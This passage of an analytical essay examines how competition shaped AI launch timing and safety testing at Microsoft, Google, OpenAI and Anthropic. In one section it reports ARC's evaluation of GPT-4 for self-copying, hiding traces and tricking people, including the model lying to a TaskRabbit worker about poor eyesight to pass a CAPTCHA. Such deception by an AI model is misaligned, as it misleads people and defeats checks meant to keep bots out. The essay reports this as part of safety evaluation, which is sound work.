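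Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. It said the results had helped shape the new Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind. According to Semafor, he later conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have missed some complaints.

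His mistake is easy to make, because complaints are a poor way to count such faults. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial of a million conversations, one in 10,000 turns abusive, and one in 50 of the affected users writes to a forum. The trial then contains 100 abusive conversations but produces only two complaints, which the engineers may never see. To learn from a trial, a company has to search the conversations themselves.

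OpenAI also seems to have warned Microsoft to go slowly with the unreleased GPT-4, because reducing its inaccurate and strange answers might take time, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report relayed by TechYes. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, from Twitter in less than a day, after users got it to produce racist messages. Scott said in February 2023 that the company had set out to solve the problems that Tay exposed.

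Microsoft did test the new Bing before launch. Brad Smith, its president, wrote that researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied possible harms and built new ways of measuring them. Microsoft also probably learned some things from the launch, such as how much long conversations contributed to the trouble. And if Gupta was talking to one of the earlier models, the complaint was only indirect evidence about a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

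Still, the evidence suggests that Microsoft was late to find a known type of fault, and that finding it did not require a wide launch. Scott may be right that no laboratory would have found it, but users in a limited trial apparently had. Microsoft could also have limited conversation length on launch day as easily as it did ten days later. The case supports the idea that developers learn from real use, but it also suggests that they can learn some of the same lessons at less risk by reading the reports from a small trial.

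### GPT-4 in India and the Deployment Safety Board

A separate dispute arose over which model Microsoft had tested in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says that the board's processes date to 2021 and that the two companies set capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release. It lists GPT-4 among the models that went through this process.

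In June 2024, a New York Times report reprinted by NZ Herald described a less orderly process. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider launch. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

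Microsoft later abandoned part of that denial. In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarizes its finding that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India without clearance from the joint board and against OpenAI's advice. After publication, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. It now seems settled that the test took place, since Microsoft had little reason to confirm it otherwise.

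A month later, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk but was concerned that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people reliably followed.

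Musk's lawyers had called Campbell as a witness, and she was generally critical of OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports her testimony that the company had shifted its focus from research toward products, and that she left after learning it would dissolve her team. Her view that the model was fairly safe did not help Musk's side, which makes it more believable. It also limits what we can conclude from the episode. Microsoft skipped a safeguard, but nobody has shown that a review would have found a danger serious enough to stop the test, or that it would have caught the chatbot's rudeness.

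Her point about precedent is still a good one. A company reviews a model to find out whether it is low-risk, so if it skips the review whenever it expects low risk, it will also skip it when that expectation is wrong. If Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing after learning of the strange behaviour is accurate, that would be more serious than the missed review. But he was repeating what he had been told about the approval, and Microsoft has not withdrawn its statement that the 2023 release passed a review.

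The Indian test is also poor evidence of a rush to answer ChatGPT. Ribas has written that OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and users were already complaining about Sydney a week before ChatGPT came out. If GPT-4 was in use in India by then, ChatGPT's success cannot have prompted the test. Microsoft may have wanted to get ahead of Google in search anyway, or may have treated the test as routine product work. Releasing a model in one market first largely fits the learning rationale, but the users did not know what they were testing and Microsoft missed at least some of their complaints.

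OpenAI's directors again heard about the test indirectly. According to Madhyamam, someone told Tasha McCauley about it informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. A later dispute suggests that the safety board's authority remained uncertain. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*, reports Mira Murati's testimony that Altman had once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board.

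### What else changed at Google

Google's case is close to a before-and-after comparison. Google was holding back a suitable model, LaMDA, when a rival released a chatbot, and within four months Google had released one too. If LaMDA and Google's knowledge of its faults stayed about the same, the rival's launch is the obvious explanation for the change, although other things also changed that winter.

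Google and its parent company cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023. At least three members of the responsible AI team lost theirs, including the head of governance and programs, which left fewer of the people most likely to object to a launch. The search business was maturing, and Fox Business reported that YouTube's advertising revenue was shrinking and that TikTok was taking business from Google. Google therefore had reasons unrelated to ChatGPT to want a new product. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January added a second source of competition, from a company with its own search engine.

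ChatGPT also gave Google information about how the public would react to a flawed chatbot. Meta's quick withdrawal of Galactica two weeks before the launch had suggested that the public would punish a chatbot that made things up, but ChatGPT made things up and still became extremely popular. Google's leaders could reasonably have concluded that a flawed chatbot would do less damage to the company's reputation than they had feared. If so, they learned from another company's deployment, though more about public tolerance than about safety.

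This could explain why Google became willing to release a chatbot at all, but it explains the hurry less well. If Google had only learned that the public was more forgiving than it had thought, it could have launched once its reviewers were satisfied, without declaring a code red or instructing a team by memo to put the response to ChatGPT first. Some Google employees had already wanted to give the public new technology as soon as possible and improve it through feedback, so the company might well have released a chatbot eventually. ChatGPT probably had more effect on when Google released one than on whether it did.

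A firm racing to be first normally has less to lose by waiting once a rival has launched, but not if its customers are leaving, as Google feared. Losing customers can lead a firm to cut testing as short as an expected rival launch would. This pressure lasts until the firm has a product to offer, whereas pressure from a rumoured launch ends once the rumour proves false.

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, suggested that Microsoft's decision to press on with Bing had forced Google to abandon its caution. The timeline only partly supports this, because Google declared its code red about two months before Bing's launch. According to an article published by the AI Now Institute, it was probably ChatGPT's release that pushed other companies to deploy, and the internal memo is consistent with this.

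### The five questions

No available account explains exactly why Google announced Bard on 6 February or why Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on 7 February. Pichai's promise to investors had committed Google to showing something soon. The one-day gap suggests that one company was reacting to the other, but it is unclear which, and both may have settled their plans earlier.

The evidence that a rival influenced the release date is much stronger for Google than for Microsoft. Ghahramani described Google's earlier policy of holding back in an interview, and the code red and the memo show that the policy changed. There is no comparable evidence that Microsoft had planned to launch its Bing chatbot later. Microsoft had been testing chatbots since 2020 and had had OpenAI's new model for months, so it might have launched in early 2023 regardless of what Google did. OpenAI's reported warning shows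 that OpenAI wanted more time, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft had ever planned to wait.

Both companies spoke of learning, but in vague terms. Google called Bard an experiment, and Bloomberg's sources say that its leaders chose the word to make the public more forgiving. Neither Gennai's statement nor the reports on the launch mention a question that the experiment was meant to answer. Microsoft had a better claim to be learning from its release, because it limited access at first and had used trials to shape the product. But its talk of a learning experience came after the chatbot's embarrassing conversations, when the company needed to explain them.

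By the time Google's reviewers found Bard unready in March, the company had already publicly promised to release it within weeks. That left some room for delay, and the reviewers' objection apparently led to more guardrails and disclaimers, but there is no sign that it moved the date. At Microsoft, neither OpenAI's warning nor the complaints from India delayed the launch.

Microsoft used what it learned from the February launch. It imposed the five-turn limit within days, but TechYes reports that the company needed months of work before people could again have long conversations with the chatbot. There is less evidence about what Google learned. In February 2024 it had to switch off a Gemini feature that generated images of people, and Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, promised "extensive testing" before it returned. Bard had no image generator when it opened, so that failure is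 weak evidence about whether Google had learned from Bard's mistakes. It suggests, though, that a year of public use had not led Google to test new features thoroughly before releasing them.

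## GPT-4 and the first Claude: two models held back

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it under its own name until March 2023. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and also waited until March 2023 to launch it. Both companies would have released their models sooner if fear of rivals had been their only consideration. The delays are the strongest early evidence that competition alone does not determine release dates, though caution was probably not the only cause of either.

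| Date | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | | Anthropic trains the first version |
| Summer 2022 | OpenAI finishes training and starts recruiting outside testers | Anthropic decides not to release it |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT on an older model | |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot, which runs on GPT-4 | |
| 8 March 2023 | | Anthropic says it has begun deploying Claude |
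| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI tests the launch version internally | |
| Mid-March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |

### Seven months of work on GPT-4

The main record of this period is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. More than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and law helped test the model. OpenAI began the red teaming with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, tested those, added safeguards and tested again, repeating this over several rounds. Staff also built automated tests to compare how readily different checkpoints produced content such as hate speech or advice on self-harm.

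The work changed how the model behaved. When a tester asked where to find unlicensed guns for sale, an early version suggested a website, while the launch version refused. On OpenAI's internal tests, the launch version scored higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding made-up statements, by 19 percentage points on open questions and by 29 points when it had to stick to a given text. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and other earlier models to train GPT-4 to avoid such statements. This supports Mira Murati's argument that feedback on an older model would help with GPT-4, and it shows that lessons from one release reached the next, although OpenAI did not say how much of the improvement came from ChatGPT's data.

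GPT-4 still posed risks. In some trials, it saved someone seeking an unconventional weapon several hours of research with no loss of accuracy, though many of its answers were too vague or faulty to use. OpenAI called its safeguards limited and "brittle in some cases".

OpenAI wrote that it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. At least one reader who copied that sentence soon after the release recorded eight months instead. The version OpenAI hosts has six months and a footnote explaining that some safety work, such as tests of earlier checkpoints, began sooner. The copied text seems to lack that footnote, so OpenAI probably corrected the figure after publication. Early August to mid-March is a little over seven months, so eight months would be the whole period rounded up, while six is plausible for the main safety work.

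But not all of this time was a delay. OpenAI probably used "finished training" to mean only the first stage, before a model learns to follow instructions, and its experts found the raw model hard to work with. Some of those months would have gone into making a usable product even without safety concerns. The public also got GPT-4 before the testing ended, through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was already running on it in February.

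Still, OpenAI's behaviour in November 2022 is hard to explain as a pure race. If executives feared that a rival's chatbot would come first, as Kevin Roose's sources said, they could have hurried GPT-4. Instead they launched ChatGPT on an older model and released GPT-4 in early 2023, roughly as planned. Fear of rivals seems to have brought ChatGPT's release forward by several weeks or more but hardly changed the timing of GPT-4.

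The theory of racing is also consistent with OpenAI's long testing of GPT-4. A firm with a long lead can test for longer with less risk of being overtaken, and nobody else had publicly released anything as strong as GPT-4. After November, OpenAI also had the leading chatbot, so it was losing few customers by waiting. A careful company would test for a long time, but so would an ordinary company that felt safe from its competitors. The difference would show in whether the tests stayed long once rivals caught up, and OpenAI reportedly tested its later models for much less time.

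### The version that outside testers did not get

One of the tests concerned a more speculative danger, that a model might copy itself to new computers and gather money and other resources without human help. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies such risks. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested the model on parts of this process, such as setting up another language model on a new server, hiding its traces, or tricking a particular person into giving up a password. In one trial the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to get help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight.

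ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the overall task, but it never received the version that OpenAI released. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that such weaknesses had limited the earlier versions. ARC also could not fine-tune the model, or train it further for the task, which might have brought out abilities that ordinary instructions did not. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the released version and fine-tune it before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement" about it. OpenAI launched GPT-4 anyway, judging that it was "probably not yet capable" of the task.

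That view may well have been right, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the gaps in its evidence. But it could have closed the first gap by freezing the model a few weeks earlier or launching a few weeks later, a small change after more than seven months. OpenAI tested the launch version internally only days before the release, which left no time for a slow outside test. Even a long testing period can therefore include only brief testing of the version people will use.

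### Acceleration risk and the forecasters

In the system card, OpenAI also considered acceleration risk, the danger that a release speeds up a race among companies. Such a race could lower safety standards, spread bad norms, and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this risk as one of its reasons for spending six months on work before the launch.

To study the risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to GPT-4's launch, such as different timing, publicity or sales methods, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that several measures would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

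OpenAI did not wait another six months, and it did not explain why in the card. It did write that it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity can have limited effect, "in particular when novel accessible capabilities are concerned". It presumably had ChatGPT in mind. The card does not make clear whether OpenAI tried to keep the GPT-4 launch quiet. If it did, it largely failed, since the launch involved partner companies and Microsoft confirmed at about the same time that Bing was using the model.

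The point about publicity is fair, but it makes OpenAI's silence about the delay more awkward. If a quiet launch cannot prevent a race, waiting is the more useful of the two measures.

OpenAI might have given several reasons for not waiting another six months. By March 2023, Google had declared its code red and announced Bard, so much of the acceleration had already happened. Holding back GPT-4 would have achieved less while Bing was offering it to the public. A delay would also have put off whatever OpenAI hoped to learn from users, and the company described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning. It might even have thought the predicted benefit too small to matter. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI's summary leaves out the indicators, the probabilities and the size of the predicted effects. The summary also doesn't date the forecasts, and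 a forecast from before ChatGPT would have been badly out of date by the launch.

OpenAI called its method of forecasting acceleration experimental. A separate evaluation of international stability found that GPT-4's effect abroad would most likely come from increased demand for competitors' products. That would mean more competition, but not necessarily lower safety standards.

OpenAI's concern about races looks genuine, since a company without it probably wouldn't have paid forecasters to study them or published a forecast that it then ignored. But the only recommendation known to have required OpenAI to give up a launch date had no visible effect on the date.

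### Why Anthropic kept Claude back

Anthropic gave its own account in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. The company wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. The remark comes in a passage explaining that Anthropic avoids publishing research that makes AI more capable because it doesn't want to speed up progress. The company added that it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems was "smaller".

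Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, and chose to continue internal safety testing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, Amodei said the company had delayed Claude by "roughly six months" because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and unsure that it wanted to be the one to start a race.

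All of these explanations date from after ChatGPT's success, when it looked good to have held back. But the pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls discussing the matter with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. Gwern understood that Anthropic's policy was to build models at the frontier for safety research but release only its second-best ones, and to wait for somebody else to move first. This is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, Anthropic did not invent the reason afterwards.

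Anthropic's size may also have contributed to the delay. It had only about 50 employees in the summer of 2022 and would have struggled to run a popular chatbot. Its public explanation for launching in March is also incomplete. A smaller gap made a launch less likely to provoke others, but it was not a reason to want one. The closest Anthropic's post comes to giving a reason is its statement that a safety-minded company needs experience in building the latest safety research into real systems "as quickly as possible".

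Amodei thinks that a developer learns a great deal from public use. At the same CFR event, he said that nobody truly knows what a model can do "until they're deployed to a million people". By that argument, Anthropic lost knowledge as well as money by holding Claude back. Amodei evidently thought in 2022 that avoiding a race mattered more than what the company would learn from users. OpenAI, which held similar beliefs about learning and races, came to the opposite conclusion with ChatGPT a few months later. So a company can sincerely believe in learning from deployment and still choose not to deploy early.

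### The delay as a costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, makes the most developed argument for taking Anthropic's restraint seriously. The paper, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, led to Helen Toner's quarrel with Sam Altman. It examines how companies and governments can make others believe what they say about AI. Because empty promises are easy to make, observers should give more weight to costly signals, which the paper defines as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss.

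"Decoding Intentions" distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building expensive testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which it keeps paying later, or reducible costs, which it pays up front but may partly recover. The paper classes the delay of Claude as an instalment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue it might otherwise have earned. According to the paper, Anthropic did this to encourage responsible norms in the industry and did not plan to recover the money through a larger market share.

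The cost of waiting affects what an observer can infer from it. Suppose, using invented figures, that holding a model back costs $10 million a month, or $60 million over six months. A company that values avoiding a race at $80 million will wait, but one that only wants to look careful, and values that reputation at $20 million, will not. An observer can therefore infer that a company that waits cares about avoiding a race. But if a careful reputation is worth $70 million, both companies will wait, and the observer can't tell which one cares about the race.

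Anthropic benefited from a reputation for caution. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety trusted Amodei more because he had withheld Claude, and such people were among the company's early staff and funders. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, by Perrigo's estimate, but only because chatbots became a huge business, which no one could have been sure of in 2022. OpenAI's own staff had expected only a modest audience for ChatGPT. If Amodei expected something similar, he thought he was giving up much less than billions, and his sincerity should be judged by what he knew at the time. Perrigo does write that Amodei realized a release could bring Anthropic fame and fortune, so he presumably expected the delay to cost the company some money.

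The bigger difficulty is that a signal can work only if others know about it. Anthropic described its decision publicly in March 2023, when the delay was ending. Some investors and acquaintances had heard about it earlier, but OpenAI's executives apparently had not, given the rumour that Karen Hao describes. People could therefore learn something about Anthropic's character from the delay afterwards, but it could not slow the race at the time.

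Imbrie, Daniels and Toner contrast the delay with the GPT-4 system card, which they treat as OpenAI's attempt at a similar signal. The card, published in March 2023, discussed acceleration risk sincerely and in detail, and researchers liked it. But it could do little to counter the effect of ChatGPT's release four months earlier, which had pushed competitors to speed up or bypass their safety reviews. Google, for example, created a fast-track "green lane" for products. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* includes the general lesson that "not all signals are intentional". Rivals took ChatGPT as the start of a race, although OpenAI had meant it as a modest preview.

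### Whether the world gained a few months

Anthropic's restraint did not stop the race from beginning, and Amodei accepts this objection. In an interview on an Indian podcast, which Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) dates to February 2026, he said that Anthropic waited until somebody else had started the arms race and then felt free to release its model. NDTV quotes him as saying that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay. He said that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI by waiting. Two years earlier, he had told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

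His estimate seems about right if its assumptions hold. Perrigo puts the decision some three months before ChatGPT. If releasing Claude then would have set off the same race, holding it back postponed the race by about three months. The rest of the six-month delay, from December to March, came after the race had begun and so cannot have postponed its start, though Anthropic may have used the time for testing.

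But the comparison leaves out the effect of building Claude. If Hao is right, OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few months early because of a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot, which would have been less likely to start if Anthropic had never trained Claude. On that account, training Claude brought the race forward by a few months, even though withholding it then delayed the race by a few months. The acceleration depends on one disputed chain of events, but it would be an example of what critics complain about in Perrigo's profile, that Anthropic adds to the competitive pressure by building frontier models, however carefully it releases them.

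Anthropic argued in 2023 that it needed such models because some dangers appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only on large ones. It accepted that this left it with a "difficult trade-off" between accelerating a dangerous technology and doing safety research on systems too weak to be relevant.

Amodei has compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever that player does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A company that holds back alone is in the worst position, since it loses the market and its competitors keep racing. Amodei concluded that he wanted to change the incentives so that companies would no longer face this choice. One attempt is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until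 it had strong enough safeguards, in the hope that competitors would make similar pledges.

### Claude 3 and the frontier

That pledge concerns safeguards and does not oblige Anthropic to wait for a rival, but some people believed the company had promised to wait. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had assured him that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. Gwern had much the same impression after the October 2022 conversation.

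In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which by some measures was the most capable AI system available to the public, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. People who had relied on Anthropic's supposed promise to stay behind the frontier felt misled. Some Anthropic employees replied that this had been the company's practice for a time but never a commitment. Other defenders pointed out that Claude 3 was only slightly better than GPT-4, by then a year old, and that OpenAI surely had something stronger on the way. In *Anthropic AI made the right call*, an online discussion of the release, one participant thought that breaking a commitment about deployment would be very bad, but doubted that releasing Claude 3 had clearly increased the risk. According to a summary in the same discussion, senior staff had privately given people the impression that Anthropic would not go beyond the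 frontier, but nobody had quotes.

The written evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of whether it promised not to advance the frontier. In its 2023 post, Anthropic said only that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and it warned against falling far behind. Even the first Claude may not have met the stricter standard of never deploying a model ahead of every public system. Its lead had shrunk but may not have disappeared when Anthropic began to deploy it, shortly before GPT-4 came out.

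The length of the misunderstanding is harder to excuse. Anthropic gained trust, and perhaps money and staff, from people who thought it would let others go first, and it apparently did not tell them plainly when that stopped being true. In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, holding back the first Claude cost Anthropic revenue but did not tie its hands, because the company had made no public promise to stay behind. It could therefore release Claude 3 without formally breaking a promise.

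## GPT-4o and o3: reports of safety testing cut to days

OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, when nobody else had released a model as strong. By May 2024, when it launched GPT-4o, a faster and cheaper model that could handle text, images and sound, Anthropic's Claude 3 had moved ahead of GPT-4 on some measures. Press reports suggest that OpenAI no longer tested for months once it had close competitors. They describe one week of tests for GPT-4o and, eleven months later, only days for o3, a much more capable model.

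### A week of tests for GPT-4o

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush their tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders, according to three people familiar with the matter. The tests were part of the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply it. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and testers completed them in one week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. The Sun Journal reprinted the report in full, and Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) summarized it.

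OpenAI did not deny any of this. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete the tests but called the timing "squeezed". He said it was "just not the best way to do it" and that the team had resolved not to do it again. Since he confirmed the critics' figure, there is little reason to doubt it, and the dispute is about whether a week was enough.

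The one-week figure, however, covers only one set of tests on a nearly finished model. In the weeks before, the team had held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Outside red teamers had been testing earlier checkpoints since early March, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). GPT-4's six months also included "iteratively aligning" the model, which means training it to behave better as well as testing it. Comparing six months with one week therefore exaggerates the change. A fairer comparison is how long outsiders could test each model before launch, which fell from up to seven months for GPT-4 to about ten weeks for GPT-4o, still a large reduction.

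Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and it did. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 19 per cent of a set of high-school hacking challenges and almost none of the harder ones. In 100 trials, it never completed a full task that involved copying itself or acquiring resources without help. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated it low in every risk category except persuasion, where the rating was borderline medium. The framework allowed the release of models rated medium or below, so a longer test would have had to find much more serious risks to change the result.

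Some former employees thought the hurry was habitual. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so he was describing earlier products. Jan Leike resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Neither remark was specifically about the test week, but Saunders's makes it harder to treat that week as an isolated case.

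### A fallback plan that protected the date

The preparedness representative had anticipated the problem. In April, he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

This makes the party invitations look less reckless, because OpenAI was going to launch something in May whatever the tests found. But it also means that a bad result could have changed which model the public received without changing the launch date. This is a sensible way to run a launch, and better than having no alternative.

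The fallback works only if somebody recognizes an alarming result in time. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results. If a tester had found something ambiguous on the sixth day, the group would have had perhaps a day or two to decide whether it justified giving up the newer model. An obvious danger would probably have triggered the fallback, but a subtle one might not have.

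OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. It describes a final round of tests before launch but doesn't date the results, so a reader can't tell which of them the advisers had in May. At least one study probably wasn't finished in the test week, because OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people on how far the model's voice changed their political opinions and asked them again a week later. METR and Apollo Research, two outside organizations that test models for dangerous abilities, assessed GPT-4o only after the text version was public.

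In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and gave GPT-4o as an example of having done so, though it published the GPT-4o findings 12 weeks after users got the model.

### The voice features that OpenAI held back

OpenAI released the text version of GPT-4o in May but held back the new voice features, which many users had expected to get at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that OpenAI put them off until the autumn because of continuing safety tests.

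The extra time led to safety improvements. Red teaming continued until late June and eventually involved more than 100 outsiders, who between them spoke 45 languages. Testers found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI added a filter that ends the conversation if it detects a voice other than the approved ones. It also trained the model to refuse requests to identify people by their voices. An early version correctly refused these requests 83 per cent of the time, and the released version did so 98 per cent of the time.

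So OpenAI could postpone a release for safety work, at least when it had found a new kind of fault. But the voice features were easier to delay than the whole model, because the text version had already launched and drawn the publicity. A live voice service is also presumably expensive to run, so OpenAI may have had reasons besides safety for waiting.

During early testing, some users had talked to the model as if they had a bond with it, with remarks such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI also wrote that it hoped to learn from public use how this would develop over longer periods and among more varied users, and that it intended to study emotional reliance further. The voice features were still reaching only a limited group, so for them this advance statement supports the learning rationale. The statement came three months after the text model's launch, too late to have been a reason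 for it.

### Google's conference and the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, I/O. Many people concluded that OpenAI had picked the date to upstage Google.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's conference, and this closeness is more suggestive than most. If OpenAI had chosen a weekday at random from the surrounding three months, the chance of landing on the eve of the conference would have been about one in 65. A launch on the same day or the day after would have seemed just as striking, and including those days raises the chance to about one in 22. Google announces its conference dates well ahead, so OpenAI certainly knew about this one. But even a deliberate choice of day would not show that OpenAI had hurried. It might have brought the launch forward, held it back, or chosen the most visible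 day in a fortnight when the model would be ready.

The Post's reporters, who had the best sources on the test week, said only that OpenAI's leaders had set the date, and did not mention Google's conference. They also reported that the preparedness representative was already worried in April about tight timing. If executives brought the launch forward, then, they had probably done so by April, rather than as a last-minute reaction in May.

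The claim that OpenAI brought GPT-4o's release forward comes from a lawsuit filed in California in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI had scheduled the release for later in 2024, that Sam Altman moved it to 13 May after learning what Google planned to show on 14 May, and that this left a week for safety tests that should have taken months. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied responsibility for the death and argued that Raine had misused the chatbot.

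If true, the allegation about the schedule would supply the missing evidence of an earlier plan and a reason for dropping it. But a complaint can contain unproven claims, and these plaintiffs have an interest in showing that OpenAI rushed. The Post had already reported the week of tests a year earlier, but the claim about the original schedule still needs support from a planning document or testimony from somebody who saw one. Unless that emerges, the documented facts are that leaders fixed a date in May, that the tests had to fit it, and that the date fell one day before a rival's event.

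### Days instead of months for o3

OpenAI's next big testing controversy concerned o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. On 11 April 2025, when o3 was expected the following week, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Staff and outside testers had recently been given just days for evaluations. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that these would normally take several months.

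A current tester called the change "reckless" and said this was a time for more caution, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources said OpenAI was hurrying its releases to keep up with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

This story had eight sources rather than three, including people outside the company as well as staff, so it is likely that many testers had only days. The sources are weaker evidence for why testing was short, because a tester knows how long the tests took but may only be guessing why the executives wanted the model out. The accounts of the story also do not give an earlier date for o3 that a rival's launch could have moved. They support the view that competition had shortened OpenAI's whole release cycle better than the view that a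 particular competitor set the date of o3.

The report is also hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had said about GPT-4o. Held had promised more time for testing in future, and the preparedness representative had said the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI did rethink it, but automated tests were a large part of the new approach.

Two of the complaints were about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse in areas such as biological weapons by fine-tuning models on specialized material. The sources said it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model released earlier that year, included such a result for GPT-4o but not for newer models. The sources also objected that tests were often run on checkpoints rather than on the released version, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

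### What a week of testing can miss

According to TechBriefly, testers had found some concerning capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months. This figure allows a rough estimate of what a shorter test would miss. Suppose that on any given day there is a fixed chance of discovering a hidden capability, and that discovery takes 60 days on average. The chance of finding it within $t$ days is then

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/60}$$

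If a company puts ten times as many people on testing and they don't get in each other's way, they can do in one day what would otherwise take ten.

| Length of test | Chance of finding it, same effort as GPT-4 | Chance of finding it, ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 69% |
| 15 days | 22% | 92% |
| 60 days | 63% | over 99% |
| 180 days | 95% | over 99% |

With five such capabilities in the model, a one-week test at GPT-4's pace would miss all of them 56 per cent of the time.

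This estimate is only an illustration, and it probably exaggerates the danger for known types of capabilities. Once a tester has spent two months discovering that a model can do something, checking the next model for the same thing might take an afternoon. The estimate applies better to abilities nobody has thought to look for. These were common with GPT-4, and a model that reasons in a new way is likely to have some too.

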